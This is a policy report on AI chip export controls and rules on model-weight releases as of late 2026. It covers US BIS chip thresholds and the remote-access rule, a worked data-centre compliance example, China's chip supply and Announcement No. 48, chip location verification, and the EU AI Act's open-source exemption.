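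A chip goes on the strictest list if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also goes on the list if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Without this second test, a buyer could get around the first one by combining many small, dense chips.

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's most advanced chips. US law covers these chips through its foreign direct product rules, which apply to a foreign-made item if it was made with certain American technology or software, or with essential factory equipment that was itself made with them. Almost every advanced chip depends on American design software and machines, so the rules cover practically all accelerators. The US government can also extend the rules, and *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (Cleary, 2025) describes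 the additions it made in December 2024.

### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The first broad controls on AI chips for China came in October 2022. They applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of the H100 with slower connections, the H800. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection-speed test and widened the controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance of about 2,400 but very fast memory, so it is good at running trained models.

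In October 2024 BIS also tried to make checks easier for trusted buyers by letting foreign data centres apply for advance approval, so that exporters would not need a separate licence for each shipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*). In January 2025 it made chip factories and packaging companies more responsible for checking their customers, requiring them to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

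The Bureau of Industry and Security published the most ambitious plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, in the same week as its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips, with few limits for 18 close allies and caps for most other countries. It also covered the weights of some closed models. Under the strictest caps, an approved company from the United States or an allied country could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and less than 7 per cent in any single country outside it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies from most other countries could each apply to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027.

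Caps of this kind would have caused problems for a regional pool that put many countries' machines in a few places. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Kenya, which would have faced a cap, went back to needing no licence for most purchases.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Two rules from 2026 matter most to shared computing. The first, in force since 15 January, eases the licensing of powerful chips for sale to China. BIS used to presume it would refuse these licences, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

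The seller's shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil. The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the United States also put a tariff on chips in the same performance range. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can collect the tariff on sales to China.

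These permissions could cover many chips. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could ask to send 500,000 to China. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, so the shipment would increase that stock by about a quarter. But the Chinese government has at times discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips, so an American licence doesn't guarantee a sale.

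The second rule closed a gap for remote users. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through a grid or cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, Macau or a Group D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Sudan). The Bureau will review applications case by case.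 Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 760 H100s. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for serious research without a licence, but far too little to train or serve a leading model of 2026.

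The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and restores the older licence requirements for several dozen other countries.

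| Transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 from the United States to China | Licence; case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| B200 to China | Licence; BIS presumes refusal |
| H200 to a Chinese company's office in Malaysia | Licence; BIS presumes refusal |
| H200 to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence |
| H200 to an American company in Malaysia | No destination licence; monthly reports |
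| H200 to a Kenyan university in Kenya | No destination licence; checks on users and uses still apply |
| H200s to a data centre anywhere that gives D:5 or Macau companies over 12 million TPP | Licence; case-by-case review |

The third line follows from the January rule, which gives a Chinese company a better chance of getting an H200 in China than in Malaysia. This is a strange result for a policy meant to keep computing power away from China, although BIS can attach testing and customer checks to a direct sale from the United States.

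All of this could change soon. The November rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it for BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule's release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

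### One data centre, two kinds of chip, four users

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 2,000 H100s that it bought in 2025. It wants to join a network with an Indonesian site that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. The network will serve a university in Nairobi, a German start-up, a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent, and a Russian software company.

The H100s are subject to US law because they rely on American technology. The company didn't need a licence to import them in 2025, but it would need one to add more now because it is not American. It would need the licence even if the new chips were built into a Malaysian-made server. Many US controls don't apply to foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the data-centre control has no such minimum.

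The Indonesian chips create a different legal risk. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Chinese AI chips, including specific Ascend models, risks breaking US export law, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS reasoned that the chips' makers had probably used American technology without a licence. If the Malaysian centre's broker program sends a job to the Indonesian site, it is unsettled whether the Malaysian company has "used" those chips. A company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips may be unwilling to take that risk. Also in May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

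The operator has to investigate who owns its customers. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so an operator can't protect itself by avoiding questions. A centre that bought its chips for local hospitals would need a licence if it later began serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it was not the original importer.

The Kenyan and German users don't count towards the threshold. The Singaporean company does, because its ultimate parent is in China, and so does the Russian company. If the Singaporean company uses 500 H100s and the Russian company uses 300, they receive about 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP. Each amount is below the 12 million threshold, but the total is 12.7 million. Adding them is the safer reading, since the rule refers to computing power provided to "companies" in the plural. Morrison Foerster advises the industry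 to submit comments on both the threshold and how computing power is added up.

When companies share a machine, it is harder to determine whether each one's use exceeds the threshold. A company that uses 1,000 chips for half of each day gets the same chip-hours as one that uses 500 all day, but its peak use is above the threshold.

The rule also adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A federation whose sites share only a login and run their own services probably doesn't qualify, but a network that automatically moves jobs to the next free machine fits the description much better. Improving interoperability can therefore make a licence necessary. If the Indonesian site serves a Chinese company, its computing power might be added to the Malaysian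 centre's total, though it is unclear whether Ascend chips would be included.

The Kenyan university could also create a problem by training a model jointly with a Chinese company. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a listed entity. That would presumably include running the company's training job through the university's account. The rule should not cover publishing the finished weights, because a Chinese company that downloaded them would not gain access to the computer that trained them. It is less clear whether the rule covers a centre that runs a model itself to answer a Chinese customer's questions.

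| Question | Fairly clear | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Are the H100s covered? | Yes, wherever they are | |
| Can the network use Ascend chips? | BIS warns that using them is risky | Whether sending a job to a partner counts as use |
| Which users count? | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | How to treat joint projects and answers from a hosted model |
| Is the total over the threshold? | One company above 12 million TPP is | How to add up customers, shared time and Chinese chips |
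| Do both sites count together? | Yes, if they are "linked data centers" | How much sharing makes them linked |

The operator could apply for a licence, limit the two companies to fewer than 760 H100s between them, or run their computing jobs on machines outside the network. If the centre already served them above the threshold before 19 November, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it risks losing future shipments. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

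Many operators will probably refuse anyone with a Chinese or Russian connection, even for tiny jobs that the rule allows, because that is easiest. The researcher in Nairobi would keep her access but might have to answer more questions, since her university's login message proves where she works but doesn't show who owns a company she works with.

The same rule would affect a computing pool run by WAICO. China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Iran and Sudan are WAICO members and are in Group D:5. A shared centre with American chips would need a licence to serve companies from these countries beyond 12 million TPP, so WAICO has a strong reason to use Chinese chips. The restrictions on linking those chips to American ones would then tend to produce two separate networks.

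### The American AI Exports Program

The United States is also trying to sell its technology to countries that might otherwise choose China's. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones to support, in consultation with other departments. A package must contain:

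- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- measures to keep the models and systems secure
- applications for particular uses, such as farming, health care or teaching

Under the order, each group names the countries or regions it wants to sell to and says who will build, own and operate the data centres. Selected packages can get help from American diplomats, and loans, guarantees and other support from federal agencies. They must still comply with export controls and rules on who may use the technology, so the programme doesn't exempt a buyer from the November rule.

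The Commerce Department asked companies to comment on the programme's design in October 2025. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the White House announced new financing efforts, a technology corps within the Peace Corps, and a scheme to include partner countries' own companies in the packages. Including these companies could make the packages more attractive to a country such as India, which has its own model developers and cloud companies. Large chip exports have also gone ahead through ordinary licensing. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, with security and reporting conditions.

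A full-stack package gives a health ministry with few engineers parts that already work together and a supplier to call when they fail. But those parts may not work with anything else, which matters when the ministry wants to replace one layer. If the package runs an open-weight model and uses standard formats for data and software, the ministry could change cloud companies and keep its applications. If it relies on a closed model and programs tuned for Nvidia's CUDA platform, changing the model or chip could mean rebuilding most of the system.

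The order requires a complete package and does not guarantee that buyers can replace its parts. One of its stated aims is for other countries to adopt American technology and standards, which would make systems compatible within an American market but make that market harder to leave. The November rule also encourages dependence on American companies. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can import accelerators without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. For a buyer there, the quickest way to get access to chips may be to use ones owned by an American company.

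Before signing a deal, a government could ask the supplier for the weights of at least one model, the right to export its data in open formats, and a test in which another company runs the government's main applications. The supplier would give up little by agreeing to these terms if its package is as good as it claims.

### What the controls have done to China's supply of chips

China has much less computing power than it would have bought without export controls. The best single indication is Epoch AI's figure of 10 per cent of the world total for China, compared with 72 per cent for the United States, though the gap also reflects how much more American companies spend. The shortage affects running AI services as well as training models. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the release of Kimi K3, which is consistent with this, although American companies also run out of chips.

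Restricted chips have still reached China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, estimates the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. That would be roughly 1.1 million H100s, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is lower, at 660,000, but its range includes 1.1 million.

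Court cases account for only part of such quantities. At $30,000 each, 660,000 H100s would cost about $20 billion. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. In March 2026 it charged three people in a case involving about $2.5 billion of server sales. House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

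The November rule seems to have affected renting immediately. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since then. Delayed contracts may still go ahead with a licence, so the lasting loss could be much smaller. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China but keep using foreign data centres to run finished models.

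Chinese chips are the main alternative. The table gives approximate figures based on the makers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei's 910C has about a third of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200. The 950DT, which Huawei's September 2025 roadmap scheduled for the end of 2026, has faster memory but a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of the 910C chips and does about 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 180 for an Nvidia system with 72 chips. CloudMatrix uses almost four times as much electricity as the Nvidia system, or about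 2.3 times as much per operation.

China has plenty of electricity, so its bigger problem is making enough chips. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which suggests the US estimate was too low. Even 600,000 910Cs could do about as much arithmetic as 460,000 H100s. Export controls on chip-making machines and fast memory make it harder for Huawei to increase production.

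Software for Chinese chips has improved partly because of open-weight models. A chip maker's engineers can study an open model to find the slow operations, write better kernels and publish the result, but they can't tune their software for a closed model they have never seen. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, the Chinese chip makers Huawei and Cambricon announced support for it the same day. DeepSeek also published kernels in TileLang, an open programming language that is easier to adapt to different chips than CUDA.

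Running a model is easier than training one. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia's for training. In January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, which it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. That is progress, but an image model of this size is much easier to train than a language model with trillions of weights.

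### A preserved lead or a faster rival

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the part of AI that is hardest for China to replace. Published methods spread within weeks, and engineers can change employers, but a chip factory takes years to build and needs machines from a few foreign suppliers. More chips let American companies run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. The advantage could grow if AI systems do more of the research, because running more of those systems would take more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money.

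Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese chip makers customers they couldn't have won otherwise. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 to 50 per cent. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it loses sales under the controls, but the mechanism is plausible. Spending months fixing Huawei's software becomes worthwhile for developers once they can't buy Nvidia's H100, and their fixes benefit everyone who later uses the same Huawei chip.

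However, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and would probably have kept supporting Huawei without American controls. The controls may have led to earlier demand and software development for Chinese chips, while also denying Chinese chipmakers the machines needed to produce good ones. So far, there is stronger evidence of a shortage of good Chinese chips than of a Chinese system that can match Nvidia's.

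Model performance is weaker evidence for the controls, because a large lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in public models. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model, despite China's small share of the world's chips. Some of that performance may depend on chips from outside the controls or on training on American models' answers, and the comparison excludes private models.

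Selling H200s again would ease the shortage that the controls created and reduce some companies' need for Huawei's chips, but it may not reverse the growth of Chinese alternatives. American rules have changed repeatedly since 2022, so a sensible Chinese buyer would keep a domestic supplier in case they change again.

The controls burden other countries too. A buyer in Thailand or Brazil now has to wait for a licence because of what someone else might do with the chips. Small chip designers may also suffer. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removes some of the ways factories can show that a design from a licence country isn't a controlled AI chip. That could slow a Brazilian company that wants to make its own accelerator and leave Brazil more dependent on existing chipmakers.

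### Proving where a chip is

If exporters could prove that a chip was still in Malaysia, BIS might need fewer licences and fewer inspections. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips before export. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that its customers could choose to install.

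Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre and is easy to fake, so most proposals for locating chips use the time a message takes to travel. As in remote attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it at once. At the speed of light in glass fibre, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

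If a server in Singapore gets an answer over optical fibre in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres, which is consistent with it being in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, or 17 if the signal travelled through the air at the speed of light. Someone can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer than the speed of light allows.

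The servers would be cheap, since 200 of them at an assumed $20,000 each per year would cost $4 million a year, about the price of 130 H100s. Adapting the chips' security software and investigating failed checks would probably cost more. A slow or indirect connection can make a compliant chip look suspicious, and a chip that is switched off cannot respond.

The method is also too coarse near borders. A result that puts a chip within 300 kilometres of Hanoi can't show which side of the Chinese border it is on. Using several servers in different directions would narrow the area if the local network is fast enough. Older chips may lack a suitable key. If someone extracts the key from a chip, a computer in Malaysia can respond in place of a chip that has moved to China. Attacks on hardware attestation show this is a realistic concern when the owner has physical access to the machine.

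Buyers may also suspect that a chip able to report its location has other, undisclosed functions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Publishing the location software for outsiders to inspect would help reduce suspicion, as would letting the buyer's government run some of the servers.

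Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. The 2,000 H100s in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company rented all of them. To enforce the November rule, BIS would still need the operator's records of its customers and their owners.

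## How governments restrict or exempt the release of models

US export law stops applying to a model's weights once somebody posts them publicly, although it continues to apply to an accelerator wherever it goes. China has drafted rules that would require a licence for some public releases of weights and grant it automatically. The European Union requires no licence, but it imposes nearly the same duties on developers of the largest open models as on developers of closed ones.

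### Why US law leaves published weights alone

The US export regulations don't apply to "published" technology and software. An unclassified item counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. The developer doesn't have to ask permission or notify anyone first, except for some encryption software.

If the government controlled a model's weights, an American company would need a licence to send them to one hospital in Dubai, but not to post the same file for the whole world, including the Chinese army. The usual justification for exempting public information is that controlling it burdens law-abiding people without keeping it from anyone else. This argument works well for a textbook that is already in libraries, but less well for a model nobody outside the company has yet, because publishing the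 model is what makes it available to others.

Free speech is the other reason. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption programs but not of printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in a book and scanned the pages abroad. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers model weights, which are billions of numbers that no human can read as an argument.

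The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept the existing exemption for open models. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained on American chips with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the developer was based. Caixin Global (2025) reports that officials exempted open models because they expected the economic and social benefits to outweigh the threat. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so the release of a stronger open model would have exempted some closed models too.

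Cheung and Wang write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the US government has had no legal tool for controlling model weights since it dropped that rule. This seems right for published weights, but closed models are different, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). The controls therefore depended on users' citizenship as well as their location. Existing US export law similarly treats showing a controlled design to a French engineer in Boston as exporting it to France.

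Citizenship is hard to check on an online service because an account is usually tied to an email address and a payment card, neither of which shows the user's citizenship. A provider that can't tell a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague has to cut off either too few people or too many. Anthropic shut down access. The government lifted the order, subject to conditions, on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

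Under the order, officials could stop the service, negotiate, and let it start again, which they could never do with published weights. But foreign customers, who had not caused the interruption, had no way to end it.

In China, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei made a related argument in a law article published that June. They wrote that a domestic closed model would keep data in the country but still leave users exposed to a supplier that can cut off the service. The suspension is a good example of this risk, though they may not have known of it when they wrote.

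On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met domestic AI companies to discuss limits on exporting advanced models, both open and closed. According to RANE, the officials had also raised the idea of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, and of restricting funding for AI start-ups. The timing suggests a response to Washington, though worries about hacking would explain the talks equally well.

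Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July despite those talks. Cheung and Wang quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, expressing surprise that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. The release made Kimi K3 available to everybody, including Americans, within seven weeks of the US government temporarily withholding a slightly stronger, closed American model from foreigners.

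### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed controls on both the export and import of AI. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have given the Commerce Department explicit authority to require licences for exporting AI systems, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

The broadest proposal on imports is Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, which would ban both imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. Read literally, the bill could make downloading Qwen a crime. The much narrower No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would keep federal agencies from using models developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for uses such as research and testing. By July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, the discussion had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that state the origin.

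Laws based on a model's origin are hard to write because many large American open models are adapted from Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models would need to define how much extra training makes one American. A labeling requirement would need the same definition, although mislabeling a model does less damage than wrongly banning it. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.

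### Announcement No. 48

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. In August 2020, when the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any deal. In *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), the Chinese law firm Han Kun explains that a separate law controls dual-use goods and technologies (those with both civilian and military uses). A model outside the catalogue could therefore still need permission under that law.

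On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (商务部 2026, Announcement No. 48). 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that 14 of these would be prohibited from export and 26 would be restricted, which means exporting them would require a licence.

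The technical limits are in an annex, and the table shows the main AI items. The numbers come from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item explainer of the annex, and the rest comes from Chinese media.

| Technology | Limit | Proposed status |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Any size | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | None reported | Prohibited |
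| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence and core government work | None reported | Prohibited |
| The most advanced large models | At least 10²⁶ training operations, or at least 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Advanced agents | Splitting a task into 20 steps, 60 agents at once, 200 tools | Restricted |
| AI that helps find software flaws | None reported | Restricted |
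| AI chip design | 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Restricted |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerators | Restricted |

"Core data" is a term from China's Data Security Law of 2021 for information that bears on national security, the economy's lifelines and major public interests. A ban on exporting models trained on core data is understandable, since models can sometimes repeat their training data. The ban should affect few commercial models.

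The limit on model size affects more of these models. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 both exceed it. Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights, according to 东方财富网's *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026). In July, 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) called K3 the largest open-source model in the world and celebrated its size as a national achievement. Three months later, that size would put a similar model on the restricted list. The ministry has not named any models that the list would cover.

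The ranking test is less predictable. Token Runner reports that a model meets this test if it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Developers don't fully control a model's rank, which depends on the choice of evaluation and on other companies' recent releases. A ninth-ranked model could therefore drop out of the restricted category within days without any change to its weights.

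It is also unclear how the hacking items apply to general models. Kimi K3.1 Pro can find software flaws and attack them, but Moonshot sells it as a general assistant. If "technology" means any model with these abilities, many good programming models would need a licence and some might not be exportable at all. If it means only specialised tools, the two items that address misuse most directly would not cover the most capable general models. The ministry's explanation doesn't settle this. 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reprints the explanation in full, quotes a spokesperson as saying that most of the listed technologies have specific technical limits.

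The item on clusters also affects the other goal in China's 2025 action plan, interoperable computing. It covers connecting more than 10,000 accelerators, which is the expertise a country needs to build a large shared centre. The draft promises automatic licences for Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, and for technology exports involved in setting international standards. A foreign government that wanted to run such a cluster itself would apparently need an ordinary licence. China would then find it easier to export computing centres that it operates than the knowledge to build independent ones.

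### How a restricted model can leave China

The spokesperson said the key question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The ministry applies this test differently to each way of supplying a model.

| Way of supplying a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
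| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| First open release | Automatic licence |
| Model already public through open-source release | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence is a permit that the authorities grant when the exporter files, without judging the case. 谢 and 黄 quote the ministry's phrase for it, "即报即出", which means roughly that the exporter files and exports at once. The draft does not put an end to Chinese open models. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow "but is making clear that it can". A developer that now needs no export paperwork would have to file some, and the ministry could later decide to examine applications one by one.

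The October draft is milder than some of the ideas behind it. In May, at a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only file paperwork for basic models, would need a security assessment for frontier models, and in principle could not openly release the most sensitive ones. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar the open release of any model whose weights could help someone make the components of chemical or biological weapons. In July the commerce ministry was consulting companies on controls over models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The draft has tiers similar to Chen's, but it gives the open release of a frontier model an automatic licence, where Chen wanted a security assessment.

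China has good reasons not to restrict open releases, since they help its chip makers and partly make up for its lack of compute. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that releasing weights changes little for China's security, because few people have enough hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the Americans with that hardware have better models. That argument is weaker for hacking, where one rented machine can be enough.

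The ministry promises WAICO's members "more convenience and support" for exports they need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Since an open release would already get an automatic licence and an API wouldn't need one, the promise matters mainly for other exports. Ethiopia's health ministry, for example, might want an unreleased Chinese model on its own servers, or help with a large cluster. The published explanation doesn't say whether members would get automatic licences for these or only faster decisions. It mentions no exception for members to the prohibited list.

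### Registration and the missing final rules

The catalogue is a draft, but since the day of the announcement companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports they have started but not finished. This interim duty lasts until the final version is in force. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in other cases the ministry specifies. On the registration form, companies must give the exporter, recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price.

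Those questions suit the sale of a factory process to a known buyer. An open release has no single recipient, country or price, and the developer can't know what people will use it for. Companies have registered open releases anyway. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax confirmed this for some of its models in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, Token Runner notes.

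Neither registration proves that a particular model meets one of the limits, because exporters have to judge for themselves whether they are covered, and a company that wants good relations with the ministry may well register when in doubt. Registration is also not a licence, so it is weak evidence of how the ministry will handle later applications. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November is better evidence. The registration duty was in force, but the interim system did not prevent the company from publishing the weights of one of the strongest open models at hacking.

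The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. By early December, neither ministry appeared to have published a final catalogue, so the automatic licences and the easier terms for WAICO members were still proposals. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who describe such revisions as routine. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. It would have to do so often in AI, because ordinary models could reach the limit of 2 trillion weights within a couple of years.

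### Europe's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that make general-purpose models available in Europe, wherever they are based. All of them must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Normally, they must also write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models.

Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The idea is that people who have the model itself need less paperwork about it. The weights don't reveal what was in the training data, so the exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy or the summary of training data.

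The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or requires certain users to sign a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's terms for large hosting businesses would therefore probably disqualify it from the exemption, regardless of its risks. A model like Switzerland's Apertus fits much better. Training its largest version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (estimated at six per weight per token), which is also below the Act's threshold for extra duties.

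That limit is 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The model also loses the exemption from documentation. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

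The exemption stops here because publishing weights helps outsiders inspect a model but does not prevent them from misusing it. The Act's preamble adds that notification is especially important before an open release, because the developer may find it harder to comply afterwards. Some of the duties fit open weights poorly. A developer has little reason to protect weights from theft after publishing them, and although the Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, it can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

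Most people who adapt a model don't take on a developer's duties under the EU AI Act. The Commission's guidelines apply those duties to someone who fine-tunes a model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A developer can avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models, for example, gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although they can use products that others build with the models.

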